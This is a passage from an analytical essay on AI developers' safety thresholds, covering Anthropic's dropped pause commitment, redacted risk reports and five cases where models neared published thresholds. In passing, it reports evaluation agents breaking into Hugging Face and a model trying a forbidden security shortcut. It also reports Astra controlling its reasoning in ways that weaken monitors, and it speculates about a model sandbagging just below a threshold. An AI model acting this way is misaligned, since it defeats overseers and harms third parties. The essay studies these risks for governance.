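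The order of two models on the virology test also reversed after Anthropic changed how it ran the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider such small differences meaningful, and all four scores are well above the threshold of 0.221. If the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved Mythos 5 above it and Opus 5 below it.

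Mythos 5.1 stayed below the evaluation threshold on only one of the three tests, the DNA test, which Anthropic plans to retire. The test's automatic grader may reject valid designs and accept some that would never produce a working virus. Retiring it seems right, because a low score gives little reassurance.

### Expert judgement in place of scores

Anthropic relies heavily on expert ratings to assess its threshold for novel weapons, which it calls CB-2. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios using Mythos 5.1, then rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 that it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and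 a third gave it 0.

Anthropic adds that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4. A 4 seems like the natural evaluation threshold for CB-2, which is about replacing world-leading specialists, but Anthropic doesn't adopt it as one or say how many experts would have to give that rating. The spread among the chemists suggests this number would matter. If one expert in three gave a 4 and the others gave a 2, the median would still be 2.

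Anthropic also paired PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The plant pathology teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best microbiology team beat one of the plant pathology teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

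On its own, this result suggests that the model can substitute for scarce expertise, and Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap. But it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, because the model rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Plant pathologists are also not the few hundred world-leading experts the threshold refers to. The conclusion may well be correct, but a different panel could have reached the opposite one from the same evidence, and no stated result would have required either panel to find that the model had reached CB-2.

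The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made this complaint about the next card, in November. Graders of a similar exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and most participants said they could not have finished in time without it. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The increase from 8.4 days to 15 helps show the trend, but without a figure for comparison, a reader can't tell whether 30 days would be alarming.

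On a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models appear to have saturated the test and because it uses simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but neither depends on the model's score, so Anthropic could have decided beforehand whether a result in that range would count.

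Anthropic shifted towards judgement because, as it explained in February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. This left it in the "grey zone" that Karnofsky describes. The laboratory trial it supported did not resolve the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### The dropped pause commitment

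Under the thresholds in its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could not meet the safety requirements for the level they had reached. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the passage. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment, though Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

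The commitment had always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. In 2023 the exception applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Under the much broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

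Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy set out demanding safeguards that the company might relax if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 sets out more modest safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever competitors do, and lists the demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to researching stronger security, keeping records of all critical development work and testing its models' alignment, among other projects.

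Anthropic's safeguard threshold for known biological weapons requires the filters that block dangerous requests to be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", the screening system it built for ASL-3. The policy gives no maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. The threshold rules out weaker filters, but a fixed level of robustness may not be enough as models become more capable and attackers more skilled.

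Anthropic sets dates for some of its plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them, by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic published the criterion, the method of comparison and the deadline beforehand, which is more than it offers for any of its capability thresholds. But it also judged the result itself, and it describes such goals as public aims rather than hard commitments.

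An appendix on competitors keeps part of the pause commitment. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

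All of these conditions require evidence about rivals that Anthropic acknowledges it may not have. The conditions also leave "soon" undefined, so if a rival seemed to be four months behind, Anthropic could reasonably conclude either that it had a lead it could use for safety work or that it didn't.

Anthropic defended the rewrite by saying that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that complying would be easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful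 would set the pace.

Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation than it has. They worry more that other developers will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.

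Mowshowitz is harsher about the past. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this had not read the policy. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. To Mowshowitz, the comment sounded like an attack on anyone who questioned whether the policy was a strong commitment. He thinks Anthropic benefited from people's belief that the promise was firm and has to accept a loss of trust for breaking it, even if that was the right decision. He credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to use it, but concludes that from now on there are "only statements of intent".

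Mowshowitz seems right about the damage to Anthropic's credibility. The exception in the earlier versions is only a partial defence, since most people would have remembered the pause rather than the footnote. But the rewrite removed one of the main reasons for keeping triggers vague. A company that no longer has to stop when it crosses a threshold risks much less by defining that threshold with a number. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without setting a numerical threshold for biology.

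### Risk reports, redactions and outside review

Anthropic offers disclosure in place of the pause. In each risk report, it must describe the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards in place. It must also state whether it believes it has crossed the policy's capability thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given competitors' models. But the required contents do not include the evaluation thresholds, so a report could give a score and a conclusion without the figure used to judge the score.

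Anthropic states its conclusions mostly in words. Headings in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August call one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", the expected harm from another "low", and containment of a third danger "somewhat likely". In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these labels how large the increase was. If "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 100, the estimate would have risen a hundredfold.

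The rules are stricter if Anthropic relies on its competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead. When it considers the industry-wide risk high and argues partly that its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its decision and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the report. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement for board approval when the company uses its marginal risk clause.

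Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, though the reason may be very general. Inside the company, at least 200 employees must receive the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

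Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reasonable outside researcher could not meaningfully judge from the public version whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust decide whether a report meets that definition. Since April the trust has also been able to demand a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

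A reviewer receives the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the quality of the reasoning and whether the redactions in the public version are justified, and must state whether any of the redacted material is important to a disagreement with the company. If Anthropic had removed an evaluation threshold, for instance, the reviewer could report that a missing figure was decisive without revealing it. That would give the public some assurance about the threshold, but only after the test.

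Williams and Freund value the reports and the roadmap, particularly because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replies that no established organisations do this kind of review and that it is treating the process as an experiment. Its November announcement showed that the trigger for review is ambiguous. The policy requires a review when a particular model crosses the AI research threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it had not yet built.

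## What happened when models came near a published threshold?

Models have come close to their developers' published thresholds several times since 2024. In the five cases below, a published number never determined what the developer did next. Either the model stayed below the number, the company dropped the number, or the threshold was only a description and the company had to judge whether the model met it. The descriptions still had some effect, mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could not show that a model was below the threshold.

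### Anthropic's replication tasks, 2024

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest trigger of the five, requiring ASL-3 safeguards for a model that passed half of the replication tasks. But Anthropic's evaluation report of May 2024 called the same result a "yellow line", or early warning. Stein-Perlman, who later criticised OpenAI's framework, objected that Anthropic could not turn a trigger into a warning without formally amending its policy. He conceded that the original threshold might have been too low, and that Anthropic had not broken its policy because no model had crossed the threshold. But he complained that Anthropic had implied it might not respond as the policy required if a model did cross.

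On 15 October 2024 he withdrew the charge because he had concluded that the policy was ambiguous and did not really contain the commitment he had read into it. Another passage described the threshold as a way to implement the sixfold safety buffer, which would place the threshold some distance below the dangerous level.

If a model had passed six of ten tasks, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 safeguards at once under the stricter of the two readings. Under the other, it could have waited, perhaps six months, until a later model had used up the buffer. An outsider could have checked the score without being able to predict Anthropic's response.

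### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's written threshold for CBRN weapons depended on the words "significantly help". In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached that threshold, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* recounts.

The policy required an affirmative case for safety, and by Karnofsky's account Anthropic could no longer make a convincing one. Anyone who had read the policy and seen the test results could have expected the decision to apply the safeguards, but without the results nobody could have known which model would be the first to need them.

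The security requirements were harder to predict. ASL-3 includes a standard for protecting model weights from theft, and about a week before the release Anthropic narrowed it. The revised standard no longer required protection against certain insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This was arguably reasonable, because trusted engineers are much harder to defend against than outside criminals. But because Anthropic made the change just before the standard was due to apply, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had corrected a badly drafted requirement or lowered the requirement to match the security it already had.

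A company that can't credibly deny that a model is dangerous can still change which safeguards the model requires. Fixing a capability threshold in advance therefore achieves less if the company can later change the safeguard threshold. In this case the policy was public, so readers could at least see what changed and when.

### xAI's draft thresholds, 2025

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) named a test and a threshold for most of the dangers it meant to track, often with a reference score. Each threshold was a placeholder, such as "X%", with an example in brackets. The final framework, from August (xAI, 2025), kept only one of the examples below.

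| Test | Example threshold, February | Reference score in the draft | Threshold in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 35.4% for the best AI models; 22.1% for experts | None |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 | None |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% for experts | Test dropped |
| BioLP-bench, laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% for experts | None |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% for the best AI model, with ten attempts | None |
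| WMDP-Cyber, multiple-choice hacking | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 | None |
| MASK, rate of lying | Under 50% | None | Under 1 in 2 |

Wherever the draft gives an existing model's score, the example threshold is below it. GPT-4 had already passed one of the two example thresholds for cyber, and the best model of 2024 had passed the other. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and described as state of the art, therefore almost certainly exceeded both.

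xAI's draft proposed thresholds that older models had already crossed, probably because xAI meant to test models with their safeguards on. The draft's wording suggests this, since it considers safeguards adequate only if a model's performance is within the thresholds. A model that could answer the questions but refused to would then pass.

This could work for questions about weapons, but legitimate security researchers also practise on hacking challenges like the 40 in Cybench. A model that could solve 20 of them would have to refuse eight to lower its score from 50% to 30%. The draft allowed for this by stating that a model with a high risk of cyber misuse might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers.

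In August xAI kept Cybench and WMDP on its list of tests but set no cyber threshold. It said independent assessors had tested its models on realistic attacks, which require finding and combining many flaws, and had found the models less capable than a human professional. For cyberattacks, it therefore relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests. Realistic attacks may well be a better measure than Cybench, but xAI gave no score for them and didn't say what score would change its conclusion. It said it planned to add more thresholds.

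The framework also came too late to serve as advance notice. xAI had promised an updated version within three months and took six. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok 4 had come out without a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the final framework are both dated 20 August, after users already had the model.

xAI broke no firm commitment. It had called the document a draft, limited it to models not yet in development, and said it would choose the real thresholds later. Still, an outsider who had relied on the draft would have expected a numerical cyber threshold of some kind, and would have been wrong.

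### Claude Mythos 5, 2026

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

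The last statement comes close to the definition of CB-2, which a model meets if such a team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Suppose a team would need 24 months to develop a weapon alone, 10 months with the specialist and 14 months with the model. The model would save 10 of the 14 months that the specialist would save. That is certainly significant uplift, but assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the model has replaced the specialist.

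Anthropic introduced protections for both kinds of weapon anyway, according to gentic.news. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions caused Claude Fable 5, the sister model, to switch the user to the older Opus 4.8. The protections therefore inconvenienced researchers with harmless questions, even though Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the threshold.

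The article on gentic.news, an AI-written summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible reason why Anthropic's formal verdict and its precautions differed. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of developing a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some step will nearly always be in doubt.

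If development has five independent steps and tests give 90% confidence that the model can help enough with each, the confidence that it can help enough with all five is only 59% (0.9^5). An assessor who wanted to be 80% sure before declaring the threshold crossed would not do so, despite strong evidence at every step.

The proposal is to add warning levels between the two thresholds and tie them to results a company can collect, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much human correction the model needs. The company would commit in advance to which result triggers more protection. Outsiders could then have predicted the protections for Mythos 5, and Anthropic would find it harder to withdraw them quietly from a later model. The protections themselves would probably have been the same, since Anthropic applied them without being obliged to.

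After its similar verdict on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand the tests that involve people, and conduct independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, came from the Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May and was about three months old when Anthropic published its verdict on Mythos 5.1.

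Outsiders could have predicted the protections against known weapons, because Anthropic already applied them to earlier models. But the policy gave them no reason to expect that a model below CB-2 would have protections against novel weapons.

### Astra, summer 2026

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments, but it gave no scores. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only six months earlier.

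#### The decisive evidence

The most persuasive evidence OpenAI later published came from attacks on real software. According to OpenAI's system card, its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used products, and standard research tools. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself that work on parts of a task.

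Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, using previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

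Other results pointed the opposite way. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the Elite category. OpenAI adds in the card that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. With only seven Elite challenges, however, a model able to solve 35% of such problems would fail all of them about 5% of the time.

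One of the two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system may not count as many. OpenAI could have cited that wording, together with Irregular's result, to rate Astra High, but it chose the more cautious reading.

A numerical threshold could have classified Astra as Critical or not, depending on which test OpenAI used. Astra would have missed a threshold of one solved Elite challenge but met a threshold of 90% on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%.

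#### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually allowed the work to resume.

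In its 18 August statement on pacing development, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models it intended to release. It cited the break-in and the finding about Astra as background.

Press reports emphasised the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. But on 1 September OpenAI said it had paused the training to harden its systems after the Hugging Face incident. The threshold may have contributed to the two-week pause, but it does not fully explain it.

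Some measures can be traced to the threshold more confidently. On 7 August OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whereas its general rule required monitoring only during training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

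The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls during the hold.

Whether this was the halt the framework required depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards, which its announcements don't date. On 7 August it listed the controls it was introducing, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. If that list was enough, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. If OpenAI first had to define the detailed standards it set over the following weeks, it should arguably have stopped all development of Astra until then, and it did not. OpenAI could also argue that the duty applies only to a model that has reached Critical,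 and in August it had said only that it could not rule this out.

#### How the release followed

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The safeguards had to keep attackers from using Astra and keep Astra from acting without authorisation. To stop attackers, OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber work to vetted users. According to the OpenAI system card, when testers asked for a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access that approved defenders receive. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria for severity. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks,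 and OpenAI then took steps to block them.

The evidence on unauthorised action was more mixed. OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut through the security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take it in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI relied on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and Astra can control that reasoning much better than its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found that it followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not complete its tests of whether monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent.

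OpenAI's leadership judged all this sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Because OpenAI had published no efficacy threshold, an outsider with the same results in August could not have predicted that judgment. An outsider could have predicted from the framework that a Critical finding would bring stricter controls, but not which work would stop or for how long.

#### The UK institute's result in December

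Three months after the release, further evidence supported the Critical rating. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had given this network stronger defences than its earlier ones and had not planted a way in. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network had done so only in April.

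GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

The conditions favoured the model, though, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence about Astra's capability, not about whether OpenAI was right to release it. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, and it resembles the complete attacks described in the framework's other definition of Critical. If OpenAI had waited for a test like this, it would have acted months later.

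### What decided the five cases

| Case | Published threshold | What decided the response | Could an outsider have predicted it? | Did the threshold change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Half the tasks, at 10% success | Nothing to decide; no model crossed it | The score could be checked, but its consequence was ambiguous | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Description | Anthropic could not rule the capability out | Yes for the safeguards, no for the narrower security standard | Probably |
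| xAI, 2025 | Example scores in a draft | xAI set no cyber threshold in the final version | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Two descriptions | Judgement | Yes for known weapons, no for novel ones | For known weapons, probably |
| Astra | Description | Attacks on real software, and judgement | Yes for stricter controls, no for their length or the release | Partly |

The only numerical triggers were Anthropic's in 2024 and xAI's examples, and neither was tested properly. No model reached Anthropic's, and xAI never adopted its examples for cybersecurity. These cases therefore can't show whether a company would keep to a firm number after an expensive model crossed it. They do suggest that a number can bind a company only if the company has firmly committed to it and said clearly what happens when a model crosses it.

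Judgement led to more caution than sceptics might have expected. With Opus 4, Mythos 5 and Astra, developers added protections before they had proof of danger, though in each case they could have found respectable reasons to wait. The default response to inconclusive evidence mattered more than the wording of the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out Critical. If the rules had required proof of danger, the same evidence could have justified doing nothing.

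But caution did not require a large sacrifice in any of the three cases. Anthropic had protections ready for Opus 4, and OpenAI could continue some of its work on Astra and release the model within a month. No developer had to shelve a finished model for a year because adequate safeguards did not exist, which was the situation that worried Karnofsky.

The cases are also a skewed sample. A company usually announces when it adds safeguards or pauses training, and journalists report it, but a decision that a model is just below a threshold may take up one sentence in a system card. The public record could therefore look much the same even if a developer had cleared three borderline models for every one it flagged.

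## Why would a threshold that exists inside a company go unpublished?

When a system card reports that a model stayed below a threshold, the company may have recorded a numerical cutoff months earlier, picked one after seeing the result, or relied on its experts' overall impression. Readers can sometimes work out which from other documents, but often can't. Companies have good reasons to keep their test questions secret, but those reasons are much weaker for the passing score.

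### Evidence that unpublished numbers exist

In the clearest case, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored below an indicative threshold on a debugging test, but the system card's text does not give the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls these thresholds "pre-determined", so the number existed before the test unless one of the two documents is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains similar evidence about the company's alert thresholds. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people several hours each, Gemini 3 Pro's combined score was "substantially below the alert threshold". In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, exceeding the alert threshold. The report gives no figure for either threshold. The cybersecurity threshold is presumably 11 or lower. It could be 6 or lower, because Gemini 2.5 Pro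 had also reached a cyber alert and the 2.5 models solved only 6 of the 12. But the company has since changed its framework and retired its other cyber tests, so the earlier alert may have been based on something else.

Other documents only suggest that a number exists. OpenAI's framework requires staff to identify an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the requirement isn't evidence that anyone applied it to a particular model. OpenAI also describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a Safety & Security Framework written for the EU's code of practice. The summary refers to a tier system that "quantifies" how much a model helps with weapons, but it describes every tier in words. The fuller document may contain the figures or just longer versions of the same descriptions.

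Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It went through each with one or two experts to estimate what every phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could automate. It then used this work to interpret its test results. The company could easily have used the same estimates to decide what reduction in cost would count as reaching the critical level, but it doesn't say that it did.

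In some areas there may be no number to publish. In its policy, Anthropic openly declines to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its decisions on weapons "holistic" and "expert-led", and its tests for misalignment have no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

Outside researchers mostly have to rely on what companies tell them about their internal thresholds. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that none of the cards specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. They say OpenAI sets such conditions internally, but their source is OpenAI's own framework.

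An auditor, unlike a reader of the system card, could compare any dated record of the threshold with the test logs to find out whether the company set the threshold before the test, after it or not at all.

### What each reason would justify hiding

A company can withhold the test questions, the passing score, or the fact that it has set one. The usual reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to all three.

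| Reason for withholding | Test questions | Passing score | Existence of a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information | Often justified | Rarely justified | Not justified |
| Keeping the test out of training data | Justified | Barely justified | Not justified |
| Commercial secrecy | Sometimes justified | Weakly justified | Not justified |
| Legal exposure | Not relevant | A motive, but a poor justification | A motive, but a poor justification |
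| Freedom to revise | Not relevant | Supports a provisional score, not a secret one | Not justified |
| Fear of misreading | Not relevant | Supports an explanation, not secrecy | Not justified |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the industry's argument about hazardous information and sorts information by how widely developers should share it. Public reports should include a model's benchmark accuracy, the general level of risk and an example question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Detailed attack scenarios should go only to trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers. Private question sets and specific model weaknesses should go to even fewer people.

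The Forum doesn't mention passing scores. A developer could argue that they belong to the "risk interpretation of evaluation results", which the Forum would keep within trusted groups. But the Forum also wants public reports to explain the analysis well enough for readers to assess the results critically, which is hard without knowing the passing score. It adds that some experts want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a capability, which is the claim a passing score usually supports.

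The hazard argument is a good reason to withhold test questions, but a weaker one for withholding thresholds. A list of the laboratory mistakes that ruin a weapons project would help anyone running one, while knowing that OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA is 54% would not. In the Astra card, OpenAI published its thresholds for biology, where concern about hazards is greatest, but left out the one for debugging, where it is hard to see any hazard. The argument is stronger for safeguard thresholds. If a company announced that it would accept a 5% success rate for jailbreaks, attackers would learn that persistence might work. But companies already publish measured refusal rates, which are more useful to an attacker than the threshold would be.

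Developers may also fear that published questions will end up in training data and inflate later scores. Reed and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for leaving out examples, though this is their guess, not the three companies' explanation. They counter that one example carries much less risk than a whole test. The concern hardly applies to publishing a threshold, because knowing the passing score doesn't help a model answer any question. One speculative exception is that a model trying to look less capable could learn the threshold from its training data and aim just below it, which would look less suspicious than failing everything.

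OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withhold commercially sensitive material. OpenAI may redact or summarize its disclosures to protect intellectual property, and Anthropic's examples include trade secrets and technical details of its training methods. Neither company lists thresholds as an example. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation methods could be commercially valuable, which is plausible, because a technique that raises a test score might also improve a product. The threshold itself reveals much less. Competitors could infer from it that a release is likely to be delayed, for instance if the threshold is 60% and the company's last model scored 55%. That would put the company at a disadvantage, but the same predictability makes a published threshold useful to everyone else.

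One reason outsiders give for companies not publishing a threshold is legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A published number would make some violations obvious, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out. Anthropic lists legal compliance as a ground for redaction, but by this it means export controls, national security restrictions and contracts, not the risk of being held to its own standards.

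OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents apart from their voluntary policies. OpenAI says its governance framework applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific regulations, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic covers statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. This fits the legal explanation, but a company might do the same to keep the documents clear. Even if the explanation is right, it is a poor justification, because the public has little reason to want a standard that nobody can show a company has broken. The best defence of keeping thresholds unpublished is that companies facing fines would publish looser ones than they use now.

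Anthropic has been the most open about wanting freedom to revise. It dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 partly because its best tests kept changing, and it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". This is a good reason to make a threshold provisional, but not to keep it secret. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, and ask them only to publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. The company could still change its interpretation. But when revisions are public, critics may treat every higher threshold as a retreat, and a company might keep a bad threshold to avoid the argument.

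The last reason is that readers might take a crude number too seriously. The Frontier Model Forum calls producing reliable risk estimates "a complex and imprecise task", and OpenAI is similarly cautious about high scores on some of its tests. A case described by Reed and colleagues shows how a number can mislead. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models would have exceeded a 50% threshold on the easier version, but neither would have on the harder one.

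Publishing the test version along with the threshold would solve most of this problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Critics objected that some of the two companies' numbers measured the wrong thing, which they could do only because the numbers were public.

Some omissions may also be oversights. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought about some of the information missing from all three cards. OpenAI may have left out the debugging threshold without having a policy of hiding it.

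### What outsiders lose

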